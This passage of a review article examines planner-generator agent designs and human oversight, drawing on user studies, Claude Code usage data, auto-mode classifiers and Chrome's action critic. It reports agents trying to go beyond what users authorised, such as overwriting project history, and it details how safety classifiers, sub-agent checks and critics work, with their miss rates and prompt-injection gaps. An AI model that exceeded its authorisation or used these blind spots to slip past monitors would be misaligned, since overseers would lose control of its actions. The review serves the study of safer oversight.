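Replanning raised the trained generator's score by about 10 percentage points, from 72 completed tasks to 89. The untrained generator gained nearly 15 points, which makes sense if a fixed plan leaves the generator to interpret search results and recover from dead ends by itself. Some of the improvement may come from the additional examples of revised plans on which Erdogan and colleagues trained the replanning version.

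The paper acknowledges that replanning after every action can be slow, but it doesn't measure how much time this adds. The successful runs collected for training took eight steps on average, so a similar task would need about eight calls to the planner instead of one. The paper suggests letting the generator decide when it needs a new plan.

Replanning also requires the planner to see what is on each page, which plan-then-execute prevents. A developer who expects attacks therefore can't simply add replanning to a confined system to gain these 10 points.

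### A stronger planner or a stronger generator

In the same table, training only the planner raised the score of an untrained pair with a fixed plan from 14.2% to 29.6%, while training only the generator raised it to 23.6%. This favours training the planner, although the comparison is not quite even because Erdogan and colleagues gave the planner 15,000 extra synthetic plans and had only 923 extra runs for the generator.

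Kim and colleagues found a slight advantage for the opposite choice, using the stronger model to generate. They paired a strong and a weak model from the same company on web research tasks, then swapped their roles. With GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano, the team completed 19% of tasks when the strong model planned and 21% when it generated. The figures were 18% and 23% for two Gemini models, and 37% and 42% for two Claude models. All three differences are in the same direction, but with 100 tasks per test, each could be due to chance.

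Using a weak model in either role lowered scores more. Teams made up entirely of the stronger model scored 34% for GPT-5 and 37% for Gemini, and putting a weak model in one role lowered those scores by 13 to 19 points. The Claude result is unclear because the paper gives two different scores for the all-strong team, 32% and 43%. A weak planner helped considerably if the correct score is 32%, but made almost no difference if it is 43%.

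In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) kept the available generators the same and changed only the planner. Each planner could use search, a code interpreter and several other models, including GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini. They tested the planners on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions; FRAMES, which tests factual reasoning; and τ²-Bench, which tests the use of software functions. They also trained their own planner, Orchestrator-8B, from the small model Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for correct answers, low cost, speed and following the user's preferences about tools.

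| Planner | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents | 18.3 min |
| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents | 8.2 min |
| GPT-5 | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 cents | 13.6 min |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5 cents | 25.6 min |
| None (GPT-5 alone with basic tools) | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents | 19.8 min |

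(The costs and times are averages for HLE and FRAMES.)

GPT-5 did much worse as a planner than when it worked alone, and worse than an untrained model with a small fraction of its ability. Su and colleagues attribute this to which models each planner called. GPT-5 mostly called GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3-8B mostly called GPT-5. Skill at answering questions therefore does not guarantee skill at delegating them. Developers should test a model as a planner before relying on its general benchmark scores.

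Training improved the small planner's accuracy and cut its costs by two thirds, but the planner was only 2 to 3 points more accurate than GPT-5 alone. On τ²-Bench, that lead depends on which GPT-5 score is used. OpenAI had reported 84.2%, which is higher than Orchestrator-8B's score, but Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7%. The cost saving is the stronger result. Orchestrator-8B called GPT-5 in only about 40% of the steps on τ²-Bench and used cheaper models or tools for the rest.

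The choice of generators still mattered a great deal. When Su and colleagues gave Orchestrator-8B a set of models that it had not seen in training and that excluded GPT-5, its score fell to 22.0% on HLE and 48.8% on τ²-Bench, though it still beat the other planners using the same set. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop, but a good planner evidently can't make up for generators that can't do the work.

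### How much detail a plan should fix

Detailed instructions from a planner are harmful when the generator has more information about the work than the planner. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, an untrained planner lowered the trained generator's score from 37.0% to 23.6% because it lacked information about the websites and wrote plans that didn't suit them.

*GRASP* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) separates what should hold for every problem from what depends on the particular problem. Before seeing the problem, the system reads a general description of the task and writes hard constraints, softer guidelines and a basic plan. It then reads the problem, works out two to four strategies separately and adapts the basic plan to each. A model scores each version from 0 to 100 against the constraints, and the system uses the highest-scoring one.

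For the schedule email, a hard constraint might be that every meeting time matches the calendar, and a guideline might be to list meetings in order. The system would add a step for two overlapping meetings only after reading today's entries.

Srivastava and colleagues ran all the competing plans on the same platform, using GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini, and turned off most of its error correction so that it could not fix bad plans. Compared with asking a model for a plan directly, GRASP improved accuracy by about 12.4% on scheduling meetings and 30.8% on logic puzzles. When they mixed two tasks, the gain reached 16.7 percentage points. They found that exploring strategies without the general constraints led to runaway errors.

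This supports fixing the constraints early and deciding the remaining steps once the details are known. It does not show how much of the gain comes from that division, because GRASP also makes several plans and chooses between them. A fairer test of the division would give a direct planner the same number of attempts and the same scoring.

### Checking actions against constraints

Once a system has constraints in a form that software can read, it can check each action before carrying it out. *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Turn LLM Agents via Behavioral Guidance* (Gürsun, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1-mini on two games. In Wordle, the player has six attempts to find a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. The model proposes a word, and software checks it against all the hints so far. If the word conflicts with a hint, the software lists the words that are still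 possible and picks one. In the other game, the player guesses a number between 0 and 10,000 from hints about how far away each guess is, which are unreliable in the early turns.

Each version of the agent played 600 rounds of each game. The guided agent consistently did better than the same model without guidance, even when the unguided model had examples of successful games to learn from. However, the guided agent also collected rules from earlier rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

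Wordle also suits this method unusually well. Its rules are exact, and any word that fits all the hints is a reasonable guess, so the software can replace a bad guess with a decent one. For the schedule email, software could check that each time appears in the calendar and correct any that doesn't. It could not tell whether the boss should know about a private appointment unless somebody had written a rule for it. If the constraints are wrong, the software will still enforce them consistently.

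### Whether stronger models still benefit

Newer models have overtaken all the ones in these experiments. Erdogan and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, Gürsun used GPT-4.1-mini, and Su and colleagues used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The newest models in the main part of the scaling study are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scores are out of date, and so is the finding that GPT-5 delegates badly, since later models may delegate better. The arithmetic of errors doesn't depend on the model, and tasks whose steps must be done in order will still be hard to divide.

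Some evidence suggests that the benefit shrinks as single agents improve. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on the same 100 web research tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and gained only 3 points from a planner with generators. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 44%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The strongest single agent gained the least, as the 45% rule predicts, though a difference of 3 tasks in 100 could easily be chance.

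But the same results give some reason to doubt that better models will make planners unnecessary. The older models gained nothing on average from a planner on these tasks, while the three newer ones gained about 8 points. Perhaps newer models are better at delegating and at using the results. If so, better models help teams as well as single agents, and the benefit of dividing the work could grow on tasks that are still hard for one model.

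The savings from dividing the work may last longer than the gains in accuracy. Orchestrator-8B was cheaper mainly because it sent easy steps to cheap models, which can remain worthwhile even if the most expensive model could do every step correctly.

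## Studies with users: reviewing the plan, the steps or the result

Checking a plan helps only if the checker recognises a bad one. In many systems the user does the checking, and experiments suggest that users often approve plans that will fail.

A user can intervene by editing the plan before it runs, approving individual actions, answering a question from the system, or reviewing the finished output.

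Users can see different errors at different points. On the schedule task, they can see from the plan that the assistant will read the wrong calendar, but they can't see a wrong meeting time because no component has read the calendar yet. The finished email shows the time but may not show which calendar it came from.

### Six ways to change a component's autonomy or authority

Safin and Balta describe six tactics for moving a component up or down the scales of autonomy and authority. The last column applies each tactic to the schedule email.

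| Tactic | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint: a pause at a fixed step, every time | Lowers autonomy | The user approves every email |
| Escalation: a pause when the system judges that it needs help | Lowers autonomy in that case | The assistant asks only about appointments that may be private |
| Delegation: another component takes over a person's sub-task | Raises autonomy | A generator drafts the message instead of the user |
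| Tool provisioning: adding or removing tools | Raises or lowers authority | The developer removes the tool that sends email |
| Tool fencing: limiting a tool's targets or inputs | Lowers authority | The email tool accepts only company addresses |
| Write staging: holding a change as a draft until someone commits it | Lowers authority | The email waits in the drafts folder |

A checkpoint stops the work for review even when the output looks good, so an auditor knows where a person was supposed to look. Escalation saves people's time, but it depends on the system detecting when it is likely to be wrong. Fencing doesn't rely on the model because the limit is in the tool's own code, so a call to a forbidden address fails even if a model has followed an injected instruction.

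Safin and Balta apply the tactics to the public body that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the right department. The designers connected an agent to the existing document system and fenced the agent so that it could read records but write only what sorting and sending required. They provisioned two missing tools, one for extracting text and one for sending email. The email tool raised the agent's authority from reading to writing. They also delegated two sub-tasks to generators, one that summarises each document and another that writes a justification for the department the system proposed.

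The main decision was whether a person should approve each email. At first, the designers used a checkpoint, where an expert reviewed the proposed department, the summary and the justification before anything went out. As the document classifier became more accurate, they replaced the checkpoint with escalation, so an expert now sees a document only when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. On the five-level autonomy scale, people are observers for most documents and approvers for the rest. The designers decided against write staging because the recipients could catch a misdirected email.

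The case shows how the settings fit together, but Safin and Balta give no error rates, so we can't tell whether dropping the checkpoint was wise. If the classifier is confident and wrong, the document goes out without review. The justification could also mislead the experts who do review documents, because a language model writes it from the summary and the classifiers' output and may make a wrong choice sound reasonable.

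### What research on older automation predicts

According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined Sheridan and Verplank's single ten-level scale of automation in 2000. Their paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, separates gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each of these to a different degree. For example, an assistant could read the calendar and detect clashes by itself, suggest a recipient, and send the email only after approval.

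*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance as long as it worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and understood the situation less well. These problems were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

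A user who only approves a planner's plans is already past that point, because the planner has selected the actions. Going by the meta-analysis, results should therefore be good in routine operation and poor when the plan is wrong. But none of the 18 experiments involved a language model, and people may react differently to a plan they can read and edit.

### Editing plans and approving steps in six everyday tasks

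*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of involvement with 248 people recruited through a crowdsourcing site. Each person did six tasks with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. The assistant wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one call to a simulated service, so no real money moved. Participants earned an hourly wage plus five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

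The study had four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group took part in planning, one in execution, one in both and one in neither. People involved in planning could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the plan ran. People involved in execution saw each proposed action and could approve it, ask for another try or fill in the action themselves. The researchers chose three tasks with flawed starting plans and three with sound ones. The table gives the percentage of correct results.

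| Task | Starting plan | No involvement | Approves steps | Edits plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Book flights | Sound | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
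| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The group that could edit the plan but not the steps had the lowest average. This group came closest to following the common advice to approve the plan and then let the generators run. The differences between the averages were not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that neither kind of involvement reliably helped.

On the currency task, the user wanted to make two trades, buying euros and selling dollars. The plan put both in one step, and the assistant turned each step into a single call, so the second trade never happened. Splitting the step would have fixed this, but approving actions could not, because the user had no way to add a step once the plan was running. Editing the plan helped, but only about one participant in eight ended up with a correct result.

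On the alarm task, the plan was already right and editing made it worse. Plan quality also fell on the other two tasks with sound plans. Of the 121 participants who had the editor, 104 changed at least one plan. Across all the tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times and split them 126 times.

The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, so reviewing it could not have prevented the assistant's error. In one step, the assistant had to select an itinerary, and it usually chose one that didn't match the request. Letting people see this choice as it happened and reject it raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%, although most of them still let the wrong itinerary through.

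The plan got the top quality score in 717 cases, but 235 of these still ended in a wrong result, nearly always because the assistant used a wrong value or failed to produce a valid call. A current model would presumably make far fewer of these mistakes.

### Why participants trusted plans that would fail

He, Demartini and Gadiraju also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted any other. In all four groups, the average share of calibrated answers was within about one percentage point of 50%. Half of the starting plans were sound, so a person who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored about 50%.

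The two groups that could not edit plans give the clearest comparison, because everyone in them saw the same six plans. On average, 87% of these participants trusted the flawed plans, the same share as trusted the sound ones. Judging by these answers, reading a plan barely helped them tell whether it was flawed. The researchers suggest that the plans were plausible enough to mislead because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

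This measure is a bit harsh on the participants. The plan for the credit card bill counted as flawed, but it led to a correct result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is the better test because it failed every time in these two groups, and between 80% and 89% of the participants trusted it. But its flaw was partly a quirk of the software. A person would understand a step that contains two trades, and participants knew only from a tutorial that the assistant would not.

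People noticed the same error more often after execution than in the plan. In the group with no involvement, 11% distrusted the currency plan, but 48% distrusted its execution. A missing trade is probably easier to see in a list of completed trades than in a paragraph that mentions both. About half of the group still accepted a wrong result, and with a real bank, users would have discovered the error only after the first trade had gone through. Write staging would help because the user could check the pending trades before the bank carried them out.

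Involvement also increased participants' workload and lowered their confidence, but this greater caution did not make their trust more accurate. People who reported more experience with automatic assistants trusted this one more and were slightly worse at judging whether its results were right.

Participants in a pilot study had rated the three tasks with flawed plans as riskier than the three with sound plans, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of plan quality. People might check a flawed plan more or less closely if the task were less risky, such as booking a holiday.

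### Editing a plan for several agents

The *Plan-Then-Execute* assistant was a single agent with a short list of steps. A plan for several generators can be harder to review because their outputs feed into one another. Magentic-UI and Cocoa, two systems for planning together with an AI agent, show the plan as a list in which the user can add, edit or remove steps. AGDebugger lets the user rewrite the messages that agents send each other.

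He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, built AMBIPOM, a prototype that draws the plan as a graph. Each box is a sub-task for one of four generators, which specialise in code, mathematics, web search and common sense, and the arrows show where each output goes. The user can run one box at a time and inspect its output before continuing.

A study with 13 people from an industry research lab, all of whom used language models at least daily, compared two versions. In the basic version, users could edit the graph by hand or write a comment that made the planner redo the whole plan. The full version also let them select and comment on just part of the plan, or have the planner merge or split boxes. Each participant answered eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in a *Harry Potter* book, starting from plans that could contain errors.

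The extra features made editing feel easier but did not improve the results. Participants answered 71% of the *Harry Potter* questions correctly with the basic version and 63% with the full one. The difference is only four answers out of 52, which is weak evidence that the features did harm. Participants spent about eight minutes on each question with either version.

The finished plans contained nearly all the essential steps, averaging 2.9 and 2.8 out of 3 on this measure. Yet about three in ten answers were wrong, even though some questions were marked fairly leniently. So these participants mostly ended up with good plans but still needed to check how the generators carried them out.

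Ten of the 13 participants inspected and cleaned up the plan before running anything, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to fix. Both groups then alternated between editing and rerunning. He, Kim and colleagues also noticed that participants checked intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted answers that looked plausible. Trust seemed to grow over the same period, although it was measured with two different questions. Participants rated language models in general 3.6 out of 7 before the study and AMBIPOM's automatic merging and splitting 5.5 afterwards. The sessions lasted up to 171 minutes, so fatigue is the obvious explanation for the lapse in checking, and it could also affect people who approve plans all day at work.

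### Whether the planner carries out the correction

A user who spots an error in a plan still has to get it fixed. He, Kim and colleagues tested such repairs without human participants, by breaking working plans and giving the planner an instruction that described the repair. On mathematics problems, the repaired plans produced the right answer 84% of the time when the planner rewrote the whole plan, 55% when it rewrote a selected part without seeing the rest, and 66% when it rewrote that part with the full plan as context.

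One participant in the user study avoided whole-plan rewrites, fearing they would ruin the plan, and compared using them to "rolling a dice". On this test the fear was mostly unfounded, since whole-plan rewrites left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged.

Real planning errors were harder to repair than the artificial ones. The researchers took 51 faulty plans from GPT-3.5 Turbo and used a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, to simulate the user. Comments on the whole plan led to a correct answer in 20 cases, and comments on a selected part did so in only one. Most of the faults were in the connections between steps, such as an output sent to the wrong place or a mismatched variable name. The overall logic was usually fine, so a person reading the step descriptions could easily have approved these plans.

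Ordinary software can find many such faults, because it can check that every input has a source and that the names match. He, Kim and colleagues recommend automatic warnings of this kind. A person could then concentrate on what software can't check, such as whether the plan does what they wanted.

### Approving the plan and letting the generators run

Plan review also becomes harder to justify as planners improve. On the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the program couldn't read, while GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans and GPT-5-mini produced five.

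Suppose a share p of plans is bad, and a reviewer with editing rights repairs a share r of the bad plans and spoils a share s of the good ones. Review increases the number of good plans only if

p × r > (1 − p) × s, which is the same as p > s / (r + s).

If a reviewer repairs half of the bad plans (r = 50%) and spoils 2% of the good ones (s = 2%), review is worthwhile when more than about 3.8% of plans are bad. If 25.5% of plans are faulty, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reviewer would raise the share of good plans by about 11 percentage points. If 2.5% are faulty, as with GPT-5-mini, the reviewer would lower that share by about 0.7 points. These values of r and s are invented, but the fall in success on the alarm task suggests that s can be well above 2%.

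The formula treats all bad plans as equally harmful, but a rare one that transfers someone's savings justifies much more checking than a common one that formats a list badly. A developer can also reduce s by letting the reviewer only approve or reject a plan, so that a reviewer's mistake causes a delay but doesn't damage the plan.

Having users approve the plan works best when the plan shows the details that could cause harm. The schedule plan includes John Doe's address, so a user who approves the plan has approved the recipient. But the plan leaves the body of the email blank, so the user still has to check the finished text for private appointments. In the plan for the trip to Japan, the important choice was also hidden, inside a step that looked harmless.

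He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest two changes that would let users see more of these choices. The first is to show the exact action beside each step of the plan. On the currency task, the user would have seen one trade where there should have been two. The second is to run the whole plan in simulation and let the user review the outcome before the real run, since people are better at noticing errors after execution. They did not test either change, and a simulation can help only if it behaves like the real service.

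The evidence against relying on plan approval is suggestive but far from settled. It comes mainly from one study of crowdworkers, who used an obsolete model and had nothing of their own at stake, and another of 13 experts, who knew the plans might be wrong. Neither study included an attacker, who could write text to make a bad action look routine. Still, both studies found failures after good plans, and better plan review would not have prevented them.

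### Oversight when several organisations are involved

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, stop them, and disregard or reverse their output. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

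Being able to stop a system helps little if the user can see only part of it. Suppose one company supplies the component that reads the calendar and another supplies the one that sends email, each with its own approval screen. The user sees a request to read the calendar on the first screen and a request to send a message to an outside address on the second. Both requests look reasonable, but neither screen shows that the message contains a private appointment from the calendar.

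International guidance drawn up in Singapore in 2026 assigns this problem to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the part of a system that coordinates the components. That operator should maintain coherent oversight of the whole chain when agents delegate to sub-agents or work across organisations. The guidance also recommends matching human checks to how risky and reversible an action is, and relaxing them only as a system proves reliable. It describes good practice, and no experiment has yet compared systems that follow it with systems that don't.

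The operator is at least well placed to do the job. The orchestrating program handles every call, and if it also records where each value came from, as CaMeL does, it can show the whole transfer on one screen. The user could then see, for example, that text from a private calendar entry is about to go to an outside address, and decide whether to allow it.

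## What systems in use show

In an experiment, researchers choose the tasks and the participants have little to lose. Usage records come from people doing their own work, so they show how closely users supervise an agent when they care about the result. But users also choose which tasks to hand over, and the company that keeps the records usually sells the agent.

### How long agents run before they stop

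Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses interactive sessions in Claude Code and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models. In Claude Code, Anthropic measured turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that existing models can handle more autonomy than users give them.

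Turn length is a rough measure, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and sub-agents can work in parallel. A long turn may also end in failure. Anthropic's evidence on results comes from its own employees, who are not typical users. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Anthropic relied on Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded.

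Experienced users check fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rise from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

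That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The sample also includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the tool more from the start.

The agent also stops on its own, which is escalation in Safin and Balta's terms. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before an action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). These figures don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

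On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%). Claude classified each call from its context, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

The 0.8% figure is a share of calls, not tasks, so it can understate how many tasks include an irreversible action. An agent that reads 100 files and then emails a customer has made one irreversible call in 101, but the task ends in an action that nobody can undo.

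### Who plans and who executes

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

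On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In a typical session, the user does most of the planner's job and the agent works mainly as a generator with wide freedom over methods. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, rising to about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions and falling to about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

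Users who seemed to know their subject got better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. After adjusting for differences such as the kind of work and its estimated value, 15% of sessions with novices were verified successes, compared with 28–33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. Good human planning may improve the outcome, but the model inferred expertise and success from the same transcript, and a session that goes well can make the user look more expert.

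The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. People probably make a smaller share of the planning decisions in those runs, since nobody is there to steer.

### Permission requests and automatic approval

By default, Claude Code used to ask before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97% and reported that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

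If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will accept 97% of them, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But Anthropic suspects that many users click through by habit, and in its controlled study, paid testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

The rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. It doesn't show that they reject the right plans, since a user can turn down a sound plan for being too ambitious or after changing their mind.

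Many users have also weakened the approval system themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let any Python program run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with an evaluator, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans from August 14, 2026. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. Riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the decision and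 keeps text injected into a web page from reaching the classifier directly. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the system goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to go beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

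Anthropic later compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. The comparison covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that share their data, and a model graded the harm. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The rates across all sessions could rank differently, because if the system flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have the higher rate overall. The comparison may also be skewed if users prefer manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

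### Checking work handed to sub-agents

Claude Code can delegate work to sub-agents, and its auto mode checks the work both when the main agent delegates it and when the sub-agent returns the result. The first check addresses a problem much like boundary laundering. The classifier that monitors the sub-agent would treat the main agent's instruction as the user's, and so treat everything in it as authorised. Auto mode therefore compares the task with the user's actual request before the sub-agent starts, and can block the delegation.

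The second check is for sub-agents that start with a legitimate task but then read an injected instruction. The classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did. If it finds a problem, it adds a warning to the result but still passes the result to the main agent.

This is weaker than Multi-CaMeL's rule, under which the interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output. A warning works only if the main agent heeds it. But auto mode lets the main agent read results and change its plan, which Multi-CaMeL mostly prevents. Anthropic doesn't report separately how often each check catches an attack.

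### Step limits and fixed workflows in companies

Coding agents are an unusual case because developers can test code and undo most changes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a wider range of industries, using interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use.

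Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most 10, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used structured workflows, in which developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent handles insurance approvals for medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It works independently within each step but cannot change the order.

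In systems like this, the developer does much of the planning before any request arrives. This resembles plan-then-execute, except that a person writes a single plan for all cases instead of a model writing a new one each time. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without such constraints, and that team used a sandbox with automated tests.

Teams limited authority as well as autonomy. One agent that investigates faults in live systems can only read data and write reports, so engineers make any changes. Another has the same access rights as the employee using it. All the interviewed teams that used a model as an evaluator also used human review. Some had experts check the outputs that the evaluator judged with low confidence, along with a random sample of those it judged with high confidence. The random sample can reveal high-confidence judgments that are wrong.

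Although 69% of deployed agents in the survey retrieved confidential data, the interviewed teams said they put quality and correctness ahead of security, which they handled through restrictions such as read-only access.

The survey can't establish how common these practices are, and Pan and colleagues present the study as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of prevalence. They recruited people through their own networks and through events, many connected with Berkeley, and every question was optional. Even a random sample of 60 answers would have a margin of error of about 12 points around the 68%.

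The sample also consists mostly of agents that reached users. If companies abandoned agents with more freedom more often than tightly limited ones, that would support the case for tight limits, but the survey has no information about abandoned agents of either kind.

### Failures in run logs

Logs of individual runs can show where multi-agent systems go wrong. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six experts read such logs and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure, known as MAST. They compared their labels and refined the definitions until they largely agreed, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labeled more runs, bringing the total to 1,642 across seven multi-agent frameworks.

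| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design and specification | 44.2% | Disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%), repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking too little or not at all (8.2%), accepting wrong output (9.1%) |

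The category in the top row includes agents that had clear instructions and disobeyed them, which is a generator's mistake as often as a planner's, so its share can't be read as the share of failures that a better plan would prevent. The runs were attempts at set tasks on research frameworks, so the shares may not hold for commercial products.

The public dataset that *ToMAS* (2026) used also covers old models. When accessed on August 27, 2026, it still consisted of runs from model families such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama. Newer models may follow instructions more reliably, which would raise the other categories' share of failures even if those failures became no more common.

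*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same labels to newer models, but only to its own investigation agents. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approved wrong output, best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B.

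Part of this gap comes from the definition, since an agent that checks its work and still gives a wrong answer has almost necessarily checked it incorrectly. The figures for successful runs are more informative. With two of the three models, around half of the successful runs contained a faulty check, so finding a fault in a failed run's log doesn't show that it caused the failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same communication failures do no harm.

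How agents are arranged probably affects which failures occur. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline with a fixed order of stages, in which later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. When agents instead criticised one another's forecasts, the group dropped a correct minority view. These are single cases, but they suggest that a fixed sequence needs a check between stages and that a debate needs a way to preserve disagreement.

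MAST may also fit poorly when several companies supply the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that agents in the systems MAST is based on share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some failures in MAST, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own private context. Other failures, such as an agent relying on another agent's confirmation without checking it, need their own names.

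### How Chrome checks its planner

Google Chrome's browsing agent, a consumer product, has separate components for planning actions and approving them. Parker (2025) explains the design on behalf of Google's Chrome security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. The planner reads web pages to decide what to do next, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. Google accepts that this exposes the planner to prompt injection.

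A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's stated goal. It sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't influence it directly. If it vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which can try a different approach or, after repeated failures, return control to the user.

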